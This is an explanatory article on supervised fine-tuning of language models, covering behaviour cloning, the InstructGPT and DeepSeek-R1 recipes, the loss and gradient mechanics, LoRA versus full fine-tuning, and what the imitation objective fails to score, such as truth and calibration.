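# Supervised fine-tuning: how it reproduces desired outputs and what it does not optimise for

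## What supervised fine-tuning is and where it comes in training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a language model behaves by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with the reply the model should give, and training makes the model more likely to produce such replies. Many researchers call this instruction tuning.

A demonstration might pair the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the reply "The capital of France is Paris." *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training chatbots, uses this question to show what fine-tuning changes. After fine-tuning, a model answers the question and stops. Before fine-tuning, it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then a question about Italy, because one quiz question often follows another.

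The untuned model may well have the answer all the same. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then ran on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based charities and a remark on which weekday began the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and ended there. Both got the name right. (Tülu 3 also went through later kinds of training, so SFT does not deserve all the credit for the tidier reply.)

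### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any stretch of text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability might sit on "Paris" and a little on "a" or "located". To produce a reply, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

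$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model viewed as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape the model's behaviour. SFT is part of post-training, but it has the same objective as pretraining, which is to lower the average negative log probability of the target tokens. It uses far less text, consisting of prompts with good replies.

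Developers wrap each demonstration in a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. To show the effect, an exercise that accompanies Lambert's textbook fine-tunes a base model with about one billion parameters on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations, and prints the model's replies to the same few prompts every 50 training steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers that end properly. This is very little training compared with what produced the base model, and much of what the model learns from it is when to stop.

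Some replies include written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. A reasoning model is trained to write these steps. Much of that training is reinforcement learning (RL), which uses replies the model samples itself. Each reply is scored, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. SFT needs no score because the training data already contains the reply the model should learn to produce.

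### Behaviour cloning

Training a network to copy a demonstrator is older than language models. In the best-known early case, *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University after training on simulated pictures of roads. Generating a set of 1,200 pictures took about six hours of computer time, and a network trained on gentle artificial bends did badly on a sharp real one.

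In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau replaced the pictures with a human driver. The person drove at about four miles per hour while the network received the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, as its input and the person's current steering direction as its desired output. After about five minutes of this, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road not used in training.

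Researchers now call this behaviour cloning, and two of its problems appeared immediately. First, a competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recording contains no examples of steering back from the edge, which the network needs once it makes a mistake. Pomerleau created these examples with software that made 14 extra versions of each image, shifted sideways by up to 1.75 metres in either direction, and corrected the steering direction to match. Second, a long straight stretch of road would erase what the network had learned about curves, so he kept a varied stock of 200 road scenes in the training set.

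*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training, describes SFT as a close relative of behaviour cloning. Both learn from an expert's examples without an explicit reward, and both perform worse in situations the examples do not cover. When behaviour cloning is used to train a van to drive, some of the missing examples can be created by shifting the camera images sideways, but there is no equally easy way to create them for essays.

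### The InstructGPT recipe

The method reached chatbots largely through InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to make its model GPT-3 follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out three steps that became the standard recipe:

1. Contractors wrote replies to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 12,725 of these demonstrations.
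2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model by RL on some 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's output as the score and a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

The first step used little data. About 40 contractors worked on the project, and half of the replies to contractor-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens. Based on average lengths, the replies in all the demonstrations, including those held back for validation, total roughly 620,000 tokens, about the length of four or five novels. The figure of 12,725 also overstates the variety, because the team made several demonstrations from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it.

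SFT still had a large effect. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least. A carefully written prompt improved it, SFT improved it further, and RL gave the best results, with the largest InstructGPT model beating plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. The SFT model also did better than two versions of GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on about a million examples each from the public collections FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the kinds of task in those collections. Public collections favour classification and question answering, which are easy to mark automatically but made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. So in this case, a close match between the demonstrations and the eventual use mattered more than having eighty times as many examples. The raters came from the same pool as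 the people who wrote the demonstrations, which could have biased the result, but a separate group who had written none ranked the models similarly.

After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to overfit, and its loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving. The team still trained for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept rising. The loss that SFT minimises was therefore no longer a reliable measure of the quality people wanted.

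### The order of stages since 2024

Later recipes kept SFT but changed almost everything else. Tülu 3, released in late 2024 with full documentation, began with SFT on about a million demonstrations. According to Lambert, most of these were synthetic, written by models such as GPT-4o rather than by contractors as before. The model was then trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short stage of RL on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.

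The Chinese company DeepSeek then tried leaving SFT out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, the first of which, R1-Zero, went straight from base model to RL. The score depended only on a correct final answer and the right format. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as general writing.

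For the second model, R1, DeepSeek alternated the two methods. SFT on a small set of long, readable reasoning examples came first, then RL on reasoning problems, then a second and much larger round of SFT, then a final round of RL. The large round, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), used 600,000 reasoning samples and about 200,000 others. The reasoning samples came from the model itself: DeepSeek sampled replies from the RL-trained checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. Here RL found the behaviour, and SFT copied it. (Accounts of the first, small round differ. DeepSeek speaks of thousands of examples, Lambert of more than 100,000.)

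*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for running SFT before RL, even though R1-Zero managed without it. The demonstrations fix the format, so that the model writes its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, and they make the later RL more stable. According to the guide, DeepSeek kept the demonstration set small to avoid fixing the style of reasoning too early. R1-Zero's scores suggest that the difference in stability is one of degree, since RL without SFT worked on problems with checkable answers. The case for SFT is stronger where a base model would hardly ever produce a usable reply unaided, because RL can only reward what the model already samples now and then.

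By 2026 the boundary between SFT and the training before it had blurred. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) divides training into pretraining, then mid-training and SFT together, then RL. Mid-training continues on the best available web text with reasoning traces mixed in, and it overlaps heavily with SFT on full traces. Both prepare the model for RL. Lambert says it is unclear whether anyone still has a true base model, one with almost no ability to write out reasoning. This affects how experiments should be interpreted, because a recent "base model" may have been trained on many worked solutions before SFT began.

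RL has grown from a small addition to training into the largest use of compute. For DeepSeek-R1 it took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, Lambert estimates that it took more than 1.7 times as many as pretraining. Training recipes have also branched. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) picks Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as the model of the year. Its recipe starts with a general SFT stage, then trains separate specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL. The specialists are finally merged into one model through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from teachers' judgements of text the student has written.

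### Adapting finished models

Outside AI laboratories, SFT is mainly a way to adapt an existing model to a particular job, and developers can start with few demonstrations. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10, recommends starting with 50 good ones, and advises rethinking the task if those 50 make no difference.

OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and a company email that a developer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives 6 January 2027 as the last day on which existing customers can start new training jobs. Developers can still fine-tune models whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers run SFT or RL on more than 30 such models, and reports one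 case in which SFT raised a small model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9 to 63.2 per cent.

Fine-tuning can improve a model on its target tasks while making it worse at others. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that this happened when the information company Thomson Reuters began with a light form of fine-tuning on commercial models. The company has since moved to a more extensive programme, with further pretraining on its own data and several stages of post-training.

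In all these examples, from the van to the legal database, the training signal is a behaviour to match. A model trained on such a signal may come to reproduce the wording of the replies, the range of replies that different writers would have given, or the skill that produced them. The signal also leaves out information. The demonstration about France contains the word "Paris", but not the fact that Paris is correct or a reason for answering the question instead of adding another one. If the contractor had written "Lyon", the same procedure would have made "Lyon" more probable.

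## How one example changes the weights

The earlier demonstration about France, with the reply "The capital of France is Paris.", illustrates the procedure. Training converts the prompt and reply into a sequence of tokens and compares the model's prediction at each point in the reply with the token that comes next. It then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions, so that those predictions would match the reply slightly better.

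### From a demonstration to a set of predictions

First, a piece of code called a chat template joins the prompt and the reply into one text and adds the markers that separate the turns. Lambert describes the usual format, in which every message has a role: "system" for standing instructions from the developer, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. If each word of the reply is one token, the model has eight tokens to learn, including the full stop and the marker that ends the reply.

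The model processes the whole row in one pass. At every position it outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A causal mask stops each position from using anything to its right, so the prediction for "Paris" depends on the question and on "The capital of France is", but not on the word "Paris" itself. The model makes all eight predictions in this one pass, whereas it would need eight passes, one after another, to generate the same reply.

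Training can process all the predictions in an example in parallel because the correct text is already available. Suppose the demonstration begins "The capital", but after "The" the model gives most of its probability to "answer". The loss penalises this, but the next prediction still starts from "The capital". Basing each prediction on the demonstrator's words rather than the model's own is called teacher forcing. Ren (2025) points out in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that in ordinary use the model has to continue from whatever it has just written.

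The network also predicts tokens within the question, such as the word after "What is the capital of". Standard SFT excludes these predictions from the loss with a mask that gives every prompt token a weight of zero and every reply token a weight of one. The model still reads the question, and the training signal still flows back through the computation that processed it. The end marker must also have a weight of one, since otherwise the demonstration would contain no signal about when to stop.

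### The loss and its gradient

With $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the reply tokens before position $t$, the loss for one demonstration is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole reply, so lowering the loss and making the reply more probable are the same thing. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61 nats. The average over tokens is the cross-entropy loss.

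The gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in the scores. Call the scores at one position $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and let $c$ be the target token. Softmax sets $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the loss at this position is $-z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = c]$$

In words, the gradient is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the target token.

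Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The capital of France is", and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 for "Paris", 0.7 for "located" and 0.1 for "a". The target is "Paris", so the loss is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, and the gradient with respect to their scores is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). The gradient points towards higher loss, so training moves the scores in the opposite direction. A step of size 1 adds 0.8 to the score of "Paris" and subtracts 0.7 from the score of "located" and 0.1 from the score of "a".

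| Token | Probability before | Gradient | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (target) | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| located | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

One step raises the target's probability to about 0.50 and cuts the loss to 0.69. The second step has less effect because the gradient at the target has already shrunk from −0.8 to about −0.5. By the time "Paris" reaches 0.99, the gradient there is only −0.01. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model still assigns low probability. In the real reply, "of" after "The capital" probably has a probability close to 1 from the start, so it contributes almost nothing to the update.

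In the first step, the score of "a" goes down, but its probability rises slightly, from 0.100 to 0.102, because the score of "located" falls much more. Probabilities have to add up to one, so changing one token's score also changes the probabilities of all the others.

### From scores to shared weights

The example cheats by moving the scores directly. In a real model the scores are the output of a long calculation with billions of weights, and only the weights can change. Backpropagation starts from the gradient on the scores and applies the chain rule layer by layer, back towards the input. The result is a number for each weight that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in it. The contributions from all eight reply tokens add up, and the optimiser then updates the weights $\theta$:

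$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice each update uses a batch of demonstrations. The usual optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

The same weights produce the replies to every other prompt, so the update changes those too. For a small step, Ren splits the effect on some other example into three factors:

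$$\Delta \log p \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A} \, \mathcal{K} \, \mathcal{G}$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap from the worked example, the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the target. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two examples are for the network, meaning how far their scores depend on the same weights in the same way. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts for the requirement that the other example's probabilities still add up to one. Ren illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. One large step on a picture of a 4 makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but hardly changes its predictions for a 0.

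Language models show a similar pattern. Ren fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 demonstrations and tracked the probability of several kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts. The demonstrated replies became steadily more probable. Rephrasings of them rose in probability at first and later fell, while ungrammatical strings of words fell throughout. Ren's explanation is that training on a target reply also raises the probability of similar replies, such as rephrasings, but every gain for the target lowers the probability of the alternatives. Once the model gives the target a probability near 1, little gap remains between its prediction and the target, so the upward effect on rephrasings becomes weaker than the downward one.

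Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that this kind of spillover could explain some hallucinations, because after SFT a model might answer question A with phrases or facts from the reply to question B. They call this explanation hypothetical. Effects between tasks are easier to establish. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on four tasks from customers of the AI company Baseten. After eight passes through the data, training on any one task had lowered the average score on each of the other three by between 0.05 and 0.44. For three of the four tasks, training on the task itself had raised its score by between 0.32 and 0.66.

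### Which tokens count, and how much

The formula for the loss does not specify how to combine demonstrations of different lengths. Suppose a batch contains one reply of 10 tokens and one of 990. If the loss averages over all tokens, the long reply supplies 99 per cent of the terms. If it averages within each reply first and then across replies, each reply supplies half the loss's weight, and a token in the short one counts 99 times as much as a token in the long one. Neither method is obviously right, because averaging over tokens gives the longest replies the most influence, while averaging over replies gives a one-word answer as much influence as a long one.

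One compromise is to adjust the learning rate to the number of tokens in each batch. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method on a Polish language model, with the aim of giving each instruction a consistent influence. The base learning rate is multiplied by the square root of the batch's token count divided by a baseline count, so a batch with four times the baseline number of tokens gets twice the learning rate.

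Conversations with several turns raise a further question, because the earlier replies could serve as targets or as context. Lambert describes two common choices. One is to score only the last reply and mask everything before it. The other is to mask the user's messages and score every reply. Under the first choice, a developer can still use the whole conversation by cutting it into several demonstrations, each of which ends with a different reply. Combining that cutting with the second choice needs some care: in a conversation with five replies, the first would appear as a target five times and the last only once. Scoring only the last reply has an advantage when the earlier ones contain mistakes, since the model then sees the mistakes without learning to make them. (Masks can also cover reasoning that is missing from a demonstration, which matters for reasoning models.)

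Developers mask the prompt by default, but the case for doing so is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard argument that a model needs to answer questions, not predict them, so scoring the prompt wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) counters that a model may struggle with unfamiliar prompts if the loss ignores them, and that full weight on the replies may make it overfit to their common patterns. The paper proposes separate adjustable weights for prompt and reply tokens, which standard SFT fixes at 0 and 1 respectively.

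*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compared fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without prompt masking on the same 30,000 synthetic examples. The average score was 38.7 with the mask and 39.4 without it. Excluding English and French, the averages were 29.7 and 31.8. One pair of runs can't settle the question, and the 0.7-point difference could well be noise. The gap may be larger in the other languages because the base model has seen little text in them, so training on the questions also helps. It already writes fluent English, so it has less to gain from predicting English questions.

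### Learning rate and number of passes

If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, each step overshoots and damages abilities learned in pretraining. Lambert puts the usual rate for SFT at 10 to 100 times lower than for pretraining. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used a peak rate of 0.0003 for pretraining and 0.00001 for SFT. Its successor, Olmo 3, used between 0.00005 and 0.00008 for SFT, partly because its training code packed several demonstrations into each row. With packing, each update averages over more useful tokens, which makes the gradient less noisy and a larger step safer.

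To test these settings, O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs on nine models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Each run was a single pass through 5,000 demonstrations. Only 38 runs failed to improve on the untuned model's loss, all at the highest learning rate tested. Among the other runs, the choice of dataset explained 69 to 88 per cent of the variation in how much the loss improved, while learning rate and batch size each explained at most 7 per cent.

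The number of epochs, or passes through the data, is harder to choose because the measures give conflicting results. With 5,000 demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples reached its lowest point by about two epochs, and after eight it had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks. Over the same period, another model's grades for the replies held steady or improved, much as human ratings had with InstructGPT.

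A likely reason is that the loss is very sensitive to overconfidence. Further passes push the probability of the demonstrated tokens towards 1, so any held-out reply with different wording gets a high loss, even if the model's own reply is just as good. O'Neill and colleagues still recommend about two epochs, because longer training eroded the models' general ability to follow instructions. New examples are a better use of compute than repeated ones. When the team replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same amount of training on 10,000, the held-out loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average.

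### Full updates or low-rank adapters

So far every weight in the model has been free to move. This is full fine-tuning, and it needs a lot of memory, because the optimiser has to store gradients and running averages for each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

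$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and the rank $r$ is the dimension they share. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 64, $A$ and $B$ together have about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The loss, the mask and the gradient on the scores stay the same. The difference is that backpropagation now ends in $A$ and $B$, which limits the changes that training can make to $W$.

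Researchers have disagreed about how much this limit hurts performance, and badly chosen learning rates seem to explain much of the disagreement. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank matched full fine-tuning. It did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, and in some settings when batches were large. It also did worse when the adapters covered only the attention layers, which move information between positions, and left out the layers that process each position separately. Raising the rank did not make up for this. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the other layers.

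O'Neill and colleagues found nearly the same, with a slight edge for full fine-tuning, which reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement while training between 3 and 13 per cent as many parameters, and its replies were graded as good or better. The customer datasets were small and unusually clean, which probably suits LoRA.

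*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained models to recognise unsafe prompts, reports a less favourable result for LoRA. Across 15 runs per method on one model, full fine-tuning averaged 84.6 per cent accuracy and LoRA 82.6. The study fixed both learning rates in advance, and both turned out to be four times too high. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for full fine-tuning and 3.4 points for LoRA, more than the 2-point gap between the methods. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate than that it is worse than full fine-tuning.

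The same problem affects comparisons between versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested ten of them, including the original, and found that they reached similar peak performance once each had a suitable learning rate. One version needed a rate less than a tenth of the original's. An experiment that gave every version the same rate could therefore make one look better only because that rate suited it.

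No single learning rate works everywhere. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about 10 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio nearer 33, with 0.001 as a good LoRA rate for models of every size they tested, but the best rate in the unsafe-prompt experiment was a twentieth of that. Thinking Machines also found that dividing by $r$ in the formula's scaling factor makes the best rate almost independent of the rank. Without that division, the best rate falls as the rank rises, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026).

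LoRA and full fine-tuning produce different models even when they reach the same score. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the weight matrices after training and found that their structures differed greatly between the two methods. Because the same weights also handle every other prompt, models with equal scores on the trained task may behave differently on other tasks.

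## What the trained model reproduces and what the loss does not score

Training on a demonstration makes its reply more probable. But the people who write demonstrations answer the same prompt in different ways, some of them wrong. The form of the loss determines how the trained model divides probability among these replies.

### The lowest loss goes to a copy of all the demonstrators

Take one prompt $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of demonstrators who give the reply $y$. If the model gives that reply the probability $p(y \mid x)$, its expected loss on the prompt is $-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \log q$ splits this into two parts:

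$$-\sum_y q \log p \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y q \log q}_{\text{entropy } H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q \log \frac{q}{p}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

The entropy measures how much the demonstrations vary, and training cannot change it. The second part is the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal learner therefore gives every reply, including mistaken ones, the same probability as the demonstrators do.

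Suppose 70 per cent of demonstrators answer A, 20 per cent answer B, and 10 per cent answer C, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. Four models would score as follows.

| Model | Probability of A, B, C | Expected loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the demonstrators | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Guesses evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 33% |
| Nearly always says A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.40 | 1% |
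| Always says A | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0% |

The best possible model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The model that always says A is never wrong, but it gives B and C a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Even guessing evenly gets a lower loss than being right 99 per cent of the time. (The KL divergence taken in the opposite order, which appears in RL, would cost the always-A model only 0.36.)

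In a real dataset most prompts have a single demonstration, so none of those prompts has replies split 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A model still learns something like these shares because training on similar prompts changes the same weights. Too many passes through the data undo this, because the model overfits to the recorded replies.

### Surprising tokens and important tokens

Within a reply, the loss adds up the surprise at each token, and surprise has little to do with importance. Take a reply of 40 tokens to an arithmetic question, in which one digit decides whether the answer is right and the other 39 tokens are ordinary wording. Model 1 gives 0.9 to each ordinary token and 0.5 to the digit. Model 2 gives 0.8 to each ordinary token and 0.99 to the digit. Their losses are

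$$-39 \log 0.9 - \log 0.5 \approx 4.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -39 \log 0.8 - \log 0.99 \approx 8.7$$

Model 1 has a much lower loss. But if the ordinary tokens allow harmless variation, such as "the total is" for "the answer is", model 2 gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time and model 1 only half the time. Model 2 would have the lower loss only if the digit were weighted more than about seven times as heavily as any other token.

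Training still pushes model 1 towards the correct digit, where its gap is 0.5, compared with 0.1 at each ordinary token. But the gaps at the ordinary tokens add up to 3.9, so most of the pressure goes into matching the demonstrator's phrasing.

Researchers have tried changing how much weight each token gets in the loss. Jiang and colleagues describe two such methods. Token Cleaning estimates how much each token contributes to the update and drops the uninformative ones. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, so in the example it would give the uncertain digit a smaller weight than the ordinary words. Neither method measures whether a token makes the answer right or wrong.

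### Truth, consequences and the limits of knowledge

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the demonstrators' tokens. Truth and usefulness affect it only to the extent that the demonstrators were right and helpful. The loss never scores the model's own replies, so a reply better than the demonstrated one does not lower it. It also does not weight errors by their consequences, so a wrong dose in medical advice adds as much to the loss as an unexpected adjective if the model gave the two demonstrated tokens the same probability.

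The loss also does not reward a model for acknowledging the limits of its knowledge. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains why using a case where the demonstrator has information that the model lacks. For example, demonstrators might look up the population of a small town and state it without hedging. A model without that information gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over plausible figures. When it answers, it samples one figure and states it with the same confidence. The model's probabilities may represent its uncertainty well, but the user sees only a single confident number.

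The mismatch affects behaviour other than stating facts. An imitator asks clarifying questions as often as the demonstrator did, even if it needs the answers more. If it is better at mental arithmetic than the demonstrator, it will use a calculator more often than it needs to. Gao expects the problem to persist in very capable models because the objective stays the same.

Developers can restore some of the missing criteria by filtering the data. Let $r(y)$ be 1 for replies that pass a check and 0 for the rest. Training only on the replies that pass changes the target distribution to one proportional to $q(y)\,r(y)$. In the earlier example, a check that removes C leaves A with 78 per cent and B with 22, and the ideal learner no longer makes the mistake.

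According to Jiang and colleagues, some researchers interpret SFT on curated data as raising a lower bound on an RL objective, here the probability that the model's own reply passes the check. The bound follows from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with $u = p/q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y) \log p(y)] + \text{constant}$$

The expectation on the right is the log probability that SFT on the filtered data raises. The inequality is close to an equality only while the model's probabilities stay near the demonstrators', so the guarantee weakens as the model moves away from them. Filtering also cannot supply a good reply that nobody wrote, though developers can sample more candidates from the model itself, a method known as rejection sampling. A filter removes only the replies that fail its check, so one that checks for correct final answers will keep a correct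 reply with a misleading tone.

### Whether imitators can surpass their demonstrators

If the ideal learner copies its demonstrators, it might seem unable to do better than they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this claim. Suppose $k$ experts supply equal shares of the data, and expert $i$ achieves an average reward of $R_i$, where the reward is any score for the quality of replies. The model with the lowest loss gives each reply the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

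$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i$$

The proof assumes that the model draws its replies from the distribution it learned, but most users of language models lower the temperature, a setting that raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $T = 0.5$, the shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent become 91, 7 and 2. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always outputs A, which is the policy with infinite loss. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, which can be right more often than any one of them.

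Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to continue transcripts of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. Each model learned only from games by players up to a certain rating, then played 300 games against versions of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500, above the players they had learned from. They did not have this advantage at a temperature of 1.

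Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly find reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in a different way, so a vote removes the blunders.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. *Transcendence* explains this by arguing that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. The stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which supports this explanation, but the comparison leaves out most of the middle game because nearly every position there is unique.

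Voting can produce large gains when errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs that 100 simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert had only 20 per cent of the facts right, and its mistakes were random. The model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' accuracy at temperature 1.

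Human errors tend to be shared, so lowering the sampling temperature can make a fine-tuned model wrong more often. If 60 per cent of demonstrators share one misconception and the rest give the right answer, a temperature of 0.5 raises the model's share of wrong answers from 60 to 69 per cent, and a temperature of zero makes it wrong every time.

Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts whose text it learns from. In the first, experts write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write most of the text on law and cryptographers most of the text on ciphers, so the model learns a weighted average that favours competent writers on each subject, and it can outperform every individual expert across the whole range of subjects. In the second, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where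 that author was born, the model may be able to say where the book's author was born.

So the ceiling exists, but it is less general than the slogan. It applies to an ideal learner that samples at ordinary temperature from equally weighted experts. The chess result shows a model making fewer mistakes than its demonstrators, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model found moves beyond their understanding.

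Low temperature has a different effect when the teacher uses it to write the training data. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 50,000 replies to mathematics problems at a low temperature and 50,000 at a high one. A student with 4 billion parameters learned more slowly from the more varied high-temperature replies but improved more. Those replies covered more of the teacher's methods, though they also included some rare and noisy examples that a small student may find hard to learn.

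### Style and capability

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. According to Jiang and colleagues, it performed comparably to much larger models. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style or format for talking to users.

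Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca collection. A judging model preferred the model's replies to reference replies 38.8 per cent of the time before training and 50.5 per cent after full SFT. When the team trained only the attention layers, the share still reached 47.2 per cent. In a separate experiment with factual questions, the same restriction let the model learn the task but almost no new facts. Much of what makes a model a better assistant therefore seems separable from what it knows, at least in a small model.

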